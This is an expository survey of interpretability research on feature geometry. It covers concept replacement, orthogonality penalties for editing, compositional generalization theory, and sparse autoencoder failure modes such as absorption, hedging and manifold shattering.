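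Some methods for image generators replace a concept instead of deleting it. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared seven replacements for the same concept, including a synonym, an unrelated concept and an empty concept. Each replacement affected only a few other concepts, and replacements closely related to the erased concept preserved other concepts best. The exceptions were "Bell Cote" and "Oboe", which got worse no matter which concept the researchers erased.

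Replacing one unit vector with another adds their difference to the representation. This difference has length 0.63 if their cosine is 0.8 and 1.41 if they are perpendicular, so a related replacement requires a smaller change. This suggests why a closely related replacement works well, although retraining a generator has more complicated effects than adding a vector.

### Training features to be nearly orthogonal

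Another approach is to make the feature directions closer to orthogonal before editing them. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) further trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, adding a penalty on the squared inner products between directions. They then fixed the directions, passed all of the layer's activity through them, and fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems.

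One theorem puts an upper limit on the average mismatch between an edit's ideal and actual effects on the output. This limit shrinks as the mean squared cosine between directions falls. The theorem assumes that each feature's probe is its own representation vector, so it doesn't cover a model that reads overlapping features with better probes.

Training can't eliminate the overlap either. For this dictionary in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound requires a typical cosine of at least about 0.02. Random directions nearly achieve this minimum, so the penalty can remove little more than the overlap that exceeds chance.

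To test edits, Miller and colleagues identified 12 features for male first names and chose 30 word problems about men. In each problem, they switched off the feature for the man's name and switched on the feature for another name, which gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the solution about 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

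Other measures improved much less. With the strongest penalty, an average of 77.3% of the original solution reappeared in the same order after the edit, compared with 76.3% without a penalty. The two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty on this measure. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that reducing overlap makes edits cleaner. It is an easy test, because a person's name does not affect the answer to a mathematics problem, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. Changing "dog" to "wolf" in a story about a family pet would be harder, since the rest of the story depends on the animal.

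### Why new combinations may require right angles

Orthogonality may also matter for a model that nobody edits. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a model can recognise familiar things in unfamiliar combinations, such as a person on top of a cat, only if some concepts have perpendicular components.

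Their theorem concerns inputs described by q concepts with two values each, such as red or blue and circle or square. Every combination of values must exist. A fixed encoder turns each input into a vector, and gradient descent trains one linear classifier per concept on some of the combinations. One permitted kind of training set contains a single input and the q inputs that each differ from it in one concept. Another contains just over half of all the combinations. The classifiers must be right on every combination, including those they were not trained on, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from.

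Under these conditions, each input's vector must be a sum of one component per concept, and the step from red to blue must be perpendicular to the step from circle to square.

The theorem's conclusion can fail when the two steps are not perpendicular. Suppose they have length one and are 45 degrees apart. If we train a colour classifier on the red circle, the blue circle and the red square, its boundary is parallel to the shape step, and it classifies the unseen blue square correctly. If we train it instead on the red circle, the red square and the blue square, the two squares are the closest pair with different colours. The boundary then lies halfway between them, at right angles to the colour step, and the classifier labels the unseen blue circle red. Some linear probe reads colour correctly in all four cases, but training produces one only from the first set. If the steps were perpendicular,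 training on either set would produce one.

The general proof uses the known result that gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin when a linear boundary can separate the classes. This boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. In the smallest training sets, only one input has the minority value of each concept, and that input must lie on the edge of the margin. Every input plays this role in some training set, and all the sets must give the same boundary, so every input lies on an edge of the margin. The colour reading therefore takes only two values, whatever the shape.

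Uselis and colleagues then show that the shortest line between the classes joins two inputs that differ only in colour. Changing the colour therefore always adds the same vector, which is parallel to the colour classifier's weights. Changing the shape does not alter the colour reading, so the shape vector must be perpendicular to those weights, and therefore to the colour vector. Perpendicular vectors also allow independent edits, because adding the red-to-blue vector changes only the colour reading. The converse of the theorem also holds, so perpendicular components are enough for classifiers to generalise from the permitted training sets.

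The requirement that classifiers work on every combination also limits how many concepts a space can hold. Uselis and colleagues prove that q concepts need at least q dimensions, however many values each concept has. In a plane, for example, three straight lines create at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations. This limit doesn't rule out superposition, because most combinations of sparse features don't occur.

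Existing models only partly fit the theorem. Uselis and colleagues tested the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image encoders on image collections that cover combinations of properties such as shape, size and position. After whitening, sums of one component per concept explained 40–60% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Steps for different concepts had average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Training therefore appears to make the steps for freely varying concepts closer to orthogonal, but not fully orthogonal.

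Encoders whose representations were closer to a sum of components also did better on unseen combinations, but this correlation across models does not establish that the geometry caused the better results. The theorem requires a model to give exactly the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learns from, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. A model that generalises well on most combinations could therefore have somewhat overlapping components.

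The argument does not apply when one concept entails another. Every dog is an animal, so no input can be a dog but not an animal, and the proof requires all four combinations of the two concepts. The theorem also does not restrict the angle between different values of the same concept, such as red and blue. If every picture shows exactly one animal, dog and wolf are values of the concept "species", and their directions can overlap heavily. They are separate concepts if a picture can show a dog, a wolf, both or neither, and the theorem then requires their components to be perpendicular, however similar the animals are.

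The theorem also requires perpendicular components for "December" and "Christmas", because a text can mention either without the other and the theorem does not depend on how often each combination occurs. The autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues gave such words overlapping directions because they were trained for average accuracy, which depends mostly on common combinations.

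## Whether tools that extract features fail when features overlap

Steering and erasing both start from a known direction. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to find directions for features that nobody has named in advance. Sparse autoencoders don't require orthogonal directions, but they make several characteristic errors when features are related. Most of these errors occur because the features appear together, and some occur even when the features' directions are exactly orthogonal.

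### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a large collection of activations from one layer of a model. For each activation h, it computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E(h-c)+b\big), \qquad \hat h = Du + c$$

The first formula is the encoder. Each of the n units has a probe vector, which is a row of E, and a constant from b. The unit's output is its probe's reading plus the constant, with negative results set to zero. The second formula is the decoder. It multiplies each output by the unit's representation vector, which is a column of D, and adds up the results. The columns of D are the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than dimensions. The vector c is a constant offset.

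Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda(u_1+u_2+\dots+u_n)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that few units are active on any one input. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest outputs. The columns of D normally have length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the outputs and lengthening the columns.

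Neither term explicitly involves angles, but the encoder handles large overlaps poorly. Suppose dog and wolf have a cosine of 0.8 and each unit's probe is its own representation vector. An input containing only dog then produces 0.8 on the wolf unit, and the encoder doesn't correct for the fact that the dog unit already accounts for the input. A different probe can cancel the overlap. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the more a unit's representation vector overlapped with others, the more its probe differed from that vector, as expected of dual probes. But exact dual probes can't exist for every unit in a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, and an encoder with a single linear step can't perform basis pursuit instead.

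### Absorption

Suppose a layer uses the earlier code for entailment and represents an input with a dog as a + r, where a is the animal vector, r is a perpendicular remainder, and both have length one. A dictionary with columns a and r reconstructs this input with two active units, each with an output of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second column is (a + r)/√2 instead, a single unit with an output of 1.41 reconstructs the input exactly, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The encoder must then keep the animal unit inactive on dogs. The probe a − r does this by giving 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs.

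The animal unit now detects only animals other than dogs, although its representation vector is still exactly a. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and reproduced it in a small experiment. They gave four features perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and trained a sparse autoencoder with four units. When the features occurred independently, each unit learned one feature perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the specific feature's unit absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general feature's unit stopped responding whenever both were present. Entailment alone caused the failure, since the directions were perpendicular.

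The trained dictionary did contain overlapping columns. In the dog example, the dog and animal columns have a cosine of 0.71, even though a and r are perpendicular. Overlap in a dictionary can therefore come from the sparsity penalty rather than from the model.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. They examined sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 units that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma 2 2B. In one of them, a unit for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The unit was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a unit specific to that word instead. The specific unit's vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main unit's, but its output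 was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

Switching off the "short" unit had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the word's first letter. After the S direction was removed from the unit's vector, switching the unit off no longer had a significant effect. This shows that the model's information about the letter had moved into the "short" unit.

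Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active units. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main unit is completely inactive and one other unit clearly dominates.

Whether absorption is an error depends on what the dictionary is for. The reconstruction is exact, and it is reasonable for the dog unit to include the animal part. But someone who uses the animal unit to find animals will miss every dog, and won't be able to tell this from the unit's typical examples.

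Splitting is a milder problem than absorption. A unit for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate units for algebra and geometry in a larger one. In one Gemma dictionary, "starts with L" had split into a unit for capital L and one for lower-case l. The two units together still cover the feature, so a researcher who has found both can combine them. With absorption, the missing cases are scattered among units for particular words.

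### Hedging

Absorption requires enough units for both features. In a narrower dictionary, one unit may have to represent both. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this case with a single unit and two perpendicular features. In the same example, animals appear in 25% of inputs, and a fifth of those animals are dogs.

If the unit's direction is exactly a, the reconstruction misses r in 5% of inputs, for an expected squared error of 0.05. Tilting the direction about 13 degrees towards r reduces the error to 0.038. The tilt adds a little false "dog" to every other animal, but this adds less error than the tilt removes on real dogs. The tilted direction contains 0.24 times as much of r as of a, which agrees with the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin and colleagues found after training. They call this hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here,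 because the tilted unit is active on exactly the same inputs.

Hedging also occurred without entailment. When the second feature was more likely to appear with the first, the unit again mixed the two, although a strong enough penalty prevented this. When the second feature was less likely to appear with the first, the unit included a negative amount of it, and the penalty didn't help. Training with two units recovered both of these correlated features correctly. Even when the features were independent, the constant offset c contained the missing feature's direction in proportion to its frequency.

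Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 units to a trained dictionary and continued training it, and they trained an unextended copy on the same text for comparison. If an old unit had contained part of a feature that now had its own unit, the old unit's vector should have changed along the new unit's direction. For Gemma 2 2B, the old units' vectors changed in this way by more than chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 units, and by far the most at 4,096 units and below. One new unit responded to style sheets in web pages. The old unit that lost the most along the new direction had responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files.

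Widening the dictionary worsens absorption and narrowing it worsens hedging, so changing the width alone trades one problem for the other. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which were designed to prevent absorption, face the same trade-off. Their first few units must reconstruct the input on their own, as must each successively larger set. An animal unit in the first set must still respond to dogs, because that set has no dog unit. But the first set is effectively a very narrow dictionary, so it hedges.

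Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general unit's probe, and hedging adds some. Chanin and colleagues therefore reduced the weight on the smaller sets until the two errors roughly cancelled. In an artificial example with one general feature and three specific ones, this produced a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma, giving each set about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several measures, but a single weighting can't make the errors cancel for every feature.

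### Curved families of features

Some related concepts form a curve, such as the circle for the days of the week. If that circle lies in a plane, three units spaced around it could reconstruct every day, but two could not, because their outputs can't be negative. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say a dictionary captures a curve when a small, fixed group of its units reconstructs the whole curve. A dictionary can instead shatter the curve, with a different unit for each stretch, or dilute it among many units that partly duplicate one another.

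They first tested this on 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. The units captured the shapes best when about four were active per input. Unrelated shapes shared units when fewer were active, and each point activated redundant units when many more were.

They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active units, and analysed the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the curves compactly, because reconstruction kept improving as units were added well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupied. To represent years, most of the autoencoders used some units that responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

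The full set of units still contains the curve, but no single unit shows it. Bhalla and colleagues say this could explain why steering with one unit often works poorly, since moving along a straight direction leaves the curve. When they tried to group related units, cosines between dictionary directions failed to separate the units for colours, days and temperatures, but measures of which units were active together succeeded. They compared only three units from each family, but the result suggests that the angle between two dictionary directions doesn't reliably indicate whether they represent the same concept.

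### Penalising overlap between directions

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises high cosine similarity between dictionary directions. The penalty targets absorption, which creates this overlap, and a related failure called composition, where independent features merge into one unit, as when "red" and "triangle" become "red triangle".

Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption, 15% less composition and 9% more distinct features than with conventional sparse autoencoders. Their autoencoders performed 6% better on a test of removing spurious correlations and similarly on other tasks. Miller and colleagues used a penalty of much the same form to make edits cleaner, but applied it to all pairs of directions.

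The method assumes that a model's real features are nearly perpendicular, so it treats large overlaps in a dictionary as mistakes. This is right for a and r. But if a model represents dog and wolf by vectors with a cosine of 0.8, a nearly perpendicular dictionary can describe them only by combining parts, such as a shared canine direction plus a remainder for each animal. That description is accurate but requires more active units. If the limit on active units is too low, the penalty makes the reconstruction worse or moves the dog and wolf directions away from the ones the model uses.

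*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) penalises a different quantity, the inner product between one unit's probe and another's representation vector. This follows the view that overlapping directions are harmless if the readout separates them. The penalty greatly reduced the number of units that were never active, but it can't prevent absorption by itself, because the absorbed dictionary incurs no penalty. The animal probe a − r is perpendicular to the dog column (a + r)/√2, and the dog probe √2 r is perpendicular to the animal column a. Muchane and colleagues rely on the structure of their dictionary to represent hierarchies and apply the penalty only to its top level.

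### Extracting features one after another

Another remedy is to change the encoder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced MP-SAE, a sparse autoencoder whose encoder uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. Matching pursuit selects the dictionary direction that has the largest inner product with the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the procedure on what remains, the residual.

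When dog and wolf have a cosine of 0.8 and the input contains only dog, the algorithm's first step selects dog and leaves no residual. This removes the false reading of 0.8 on wolf without a special probe. When the input is a + r and the columns are a and r, the algorithm extracts a and r in turn, each with the correct value. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just selected.

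But if dog and wolf are both present, each has an inner product of 1.8 with the input. The algorithm gives a value of 1.8 to whichever it selects first and only 0.36 to the other. Matching pursuit therefore works well for overlapping features that seldom occur together, and for features that occur together but have perpendicular directions.

This corresponds to conditional orthogonality, which Costa and colleagues assume. It requires concepts at different levels of a hierarchy to have perpendicular directions but allows concepts at the same level to overlap. They attribute the idea to Park and colleagues, who found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", but the vector for "mammal" itself is not. The condition therefore fits a dictionary whose more specific entries are remainders, such as r.

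One test used 11 general artificial concepts, three of which had three specific concepts each, for a total of 20. When overlap within levels was low, two standard sparse autoencoders showed absorption. A Matryoshka version kept the levels apart but introduced negative overlaps between specific concepts under the same general one. Only MP-SAE recovered the relations both between and within levels, and it also failed when overlap within levels was high.

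On four image models, MP-SAE also explained more of the variance with the same number of active units. Costa and colleagues measured overlap by summing the absolute values of the cosines between one direction and a group of others. By this measure, MP-SAE's full dictionary overlapped more than conventional ones, but the directions it selected for the same input overlapped less. An orthogonality penalty lowers overlap across the whole dictionary, but reading an input depends on overlap among the features active on it.

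The evidence comes mostly from artificial data and image models, with only preliminary results for language. Costa and colleagues warn that the method may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy, and that an early wrong selection can cause errors in later ones.

### Whether larger dictionaries solve the problem

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that many of these failures come from dictionaries with too few units or too few active ones. They assume that a model has a fixed list of "atomic" features, at most k of which are active on any input. Instead of orthogonality, they require a lower restricted isometry condition on the matrix A of representation vectors:

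$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

The condition requires that no small set of directions comes close to cancelling out. It still allows a great deal of overlap. Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 satisfy it with γ = 0.44, as does any number of linearly independent directions that all have a cosine of 0.8 with one another. The 120-degree arrangement of dog, wolf and invoice fails it for every positive γ once k is at least 2, because the three vectors cancel. By comparison, a theorem that Bhalla and colleagues use to guarantee capture of a circle requires every pair of dictionary directions to have a cosine below 1/3.

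Peng and colleagues prove that if the atomic features occur in enough combinations, any dictionary that is smaller than the list of atomic features but still reproduces every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active units as that list. For example, a single unit for a tree beside a sidewalk saves space, but describing a tree alone then takes two units, that one and another meaning "no sidewalk".

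Real dictionaries are too small to include every feature. A second theorem states that training still recovers the most common ones. Feature i is recovered if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m')$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, m′ is the size of the dictionary, T(m′) is the sum of these shares for all but the m′ most common features, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m′) shrinks and more features meet the condition.

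Peng and colleagues use a family of three features (pet, dog and cat) to explain the failures. With one unit for the family, the best direction is mostly pet with a little dog and cat mixed in, the same mixture as in hedging. With two units, the best directions are pet plus dog and pet plus cat, so no unit responds to pets in general. With three units, pet can have its own unit.

This seems to contradict the first absorption experiment, where four units were enough for four features and absorption still occurred. But every active feature in that experiment had a value of 1, so subtracting the specific feature's value from the general unit's output, as absorption requires, gave exactly zero. Peng and colleagues allow a specific feature to be stronger than the general one. The subtraction would then require a negative output, which the units can't produce. Their theory also fixes the number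 of active units, with no benefit for using fewer. More units therefore prevent absorption only if strengths vary in this way and the sparsity limit allows both units to be active.

### What the tests found

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for tasks such as search. They counted two directions from different dictionaries as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-unit dictionaries, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15% of theirs, and usually about 1%.

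Chance can't explain these matches. Among 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with it. This makes the result more informative than some common evaluations. Shi and colleagues report that, on those evaluations, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

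General features also reappeared at large sizes. The table shows how often one model's unit for "starts with a" was active on words beginning with particular letter pairs.

| Units in dictionary | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate units for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of the general feature. Across hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, average recovery at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 units. But the dip at medium sizes disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active units as the largest. The dip may therefore be due more to too strict a limit on active units than to dictionary size.

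Related directions also overlapped less in the larger dictionary. For directions representing two-letter beginnings such as "ap" and "ad", the median cosine fell from 0.144 with 32,768 units to 0.008 with 131,072. The larger dictionary also had twice as many active units, so it is again hard to tell which change caused the drop. Some of the clustering seen in dictionaries may come from units that share a general feature, and larger dictionaries or more active units might remove it.

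### What remains unsettled

Both models in these tests embed complete texts, and Peng and colleagues leave the internal layers of text-generating models for future work. Their recovery theorem also gives a weak guarantee. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For 131,072 units, that is about 360, ignoring constant factors. Simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

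Nearly a third of the directions in the 4,096-unit dictionaries did not persist. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found that only some units in one dictionary had close counterparts in another trained on identical data. The units without counterparts were often just as easy to interpret, so they weren't simply noise. Under atomic theory, they could be mixtures or rare features that a larger dictionary would settle. Bhalla and colleagues would expect some of them because a curve can be divided among units in many equally good ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* casts doubt on whether these tools find a unique and complete list of features. Chanin and colleagues' absorption paper describes related work in which a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the first one's dictionary, broke a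 unit for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Features that always occur together also cannot be separated, whatever the size of the dictionary. If every text that mentioned December also mentioned Christmas, and the values of the two features always rose and fell together, the activations would contain only a fixed combination of their vectors. The main recovery theorem therefore requires that, in any pair of features, each appears reasonably often without the other.

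Entailment violates that requirement, since a dog never appears without an animal. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for hierarchies, but it guarantees only that training finds when each feature is active, not its direction. We can subtract any positive multiple of the animal vector from the dog vector and keep the activations the same by increasing the animal feature's value on dogs. This changes the angle between the two directions, but each feature is still active on the same inputs. We therefore can't tell whether "dog" and "animal" are orthogonal, even from a perfect reconstruction with the right number of active units.
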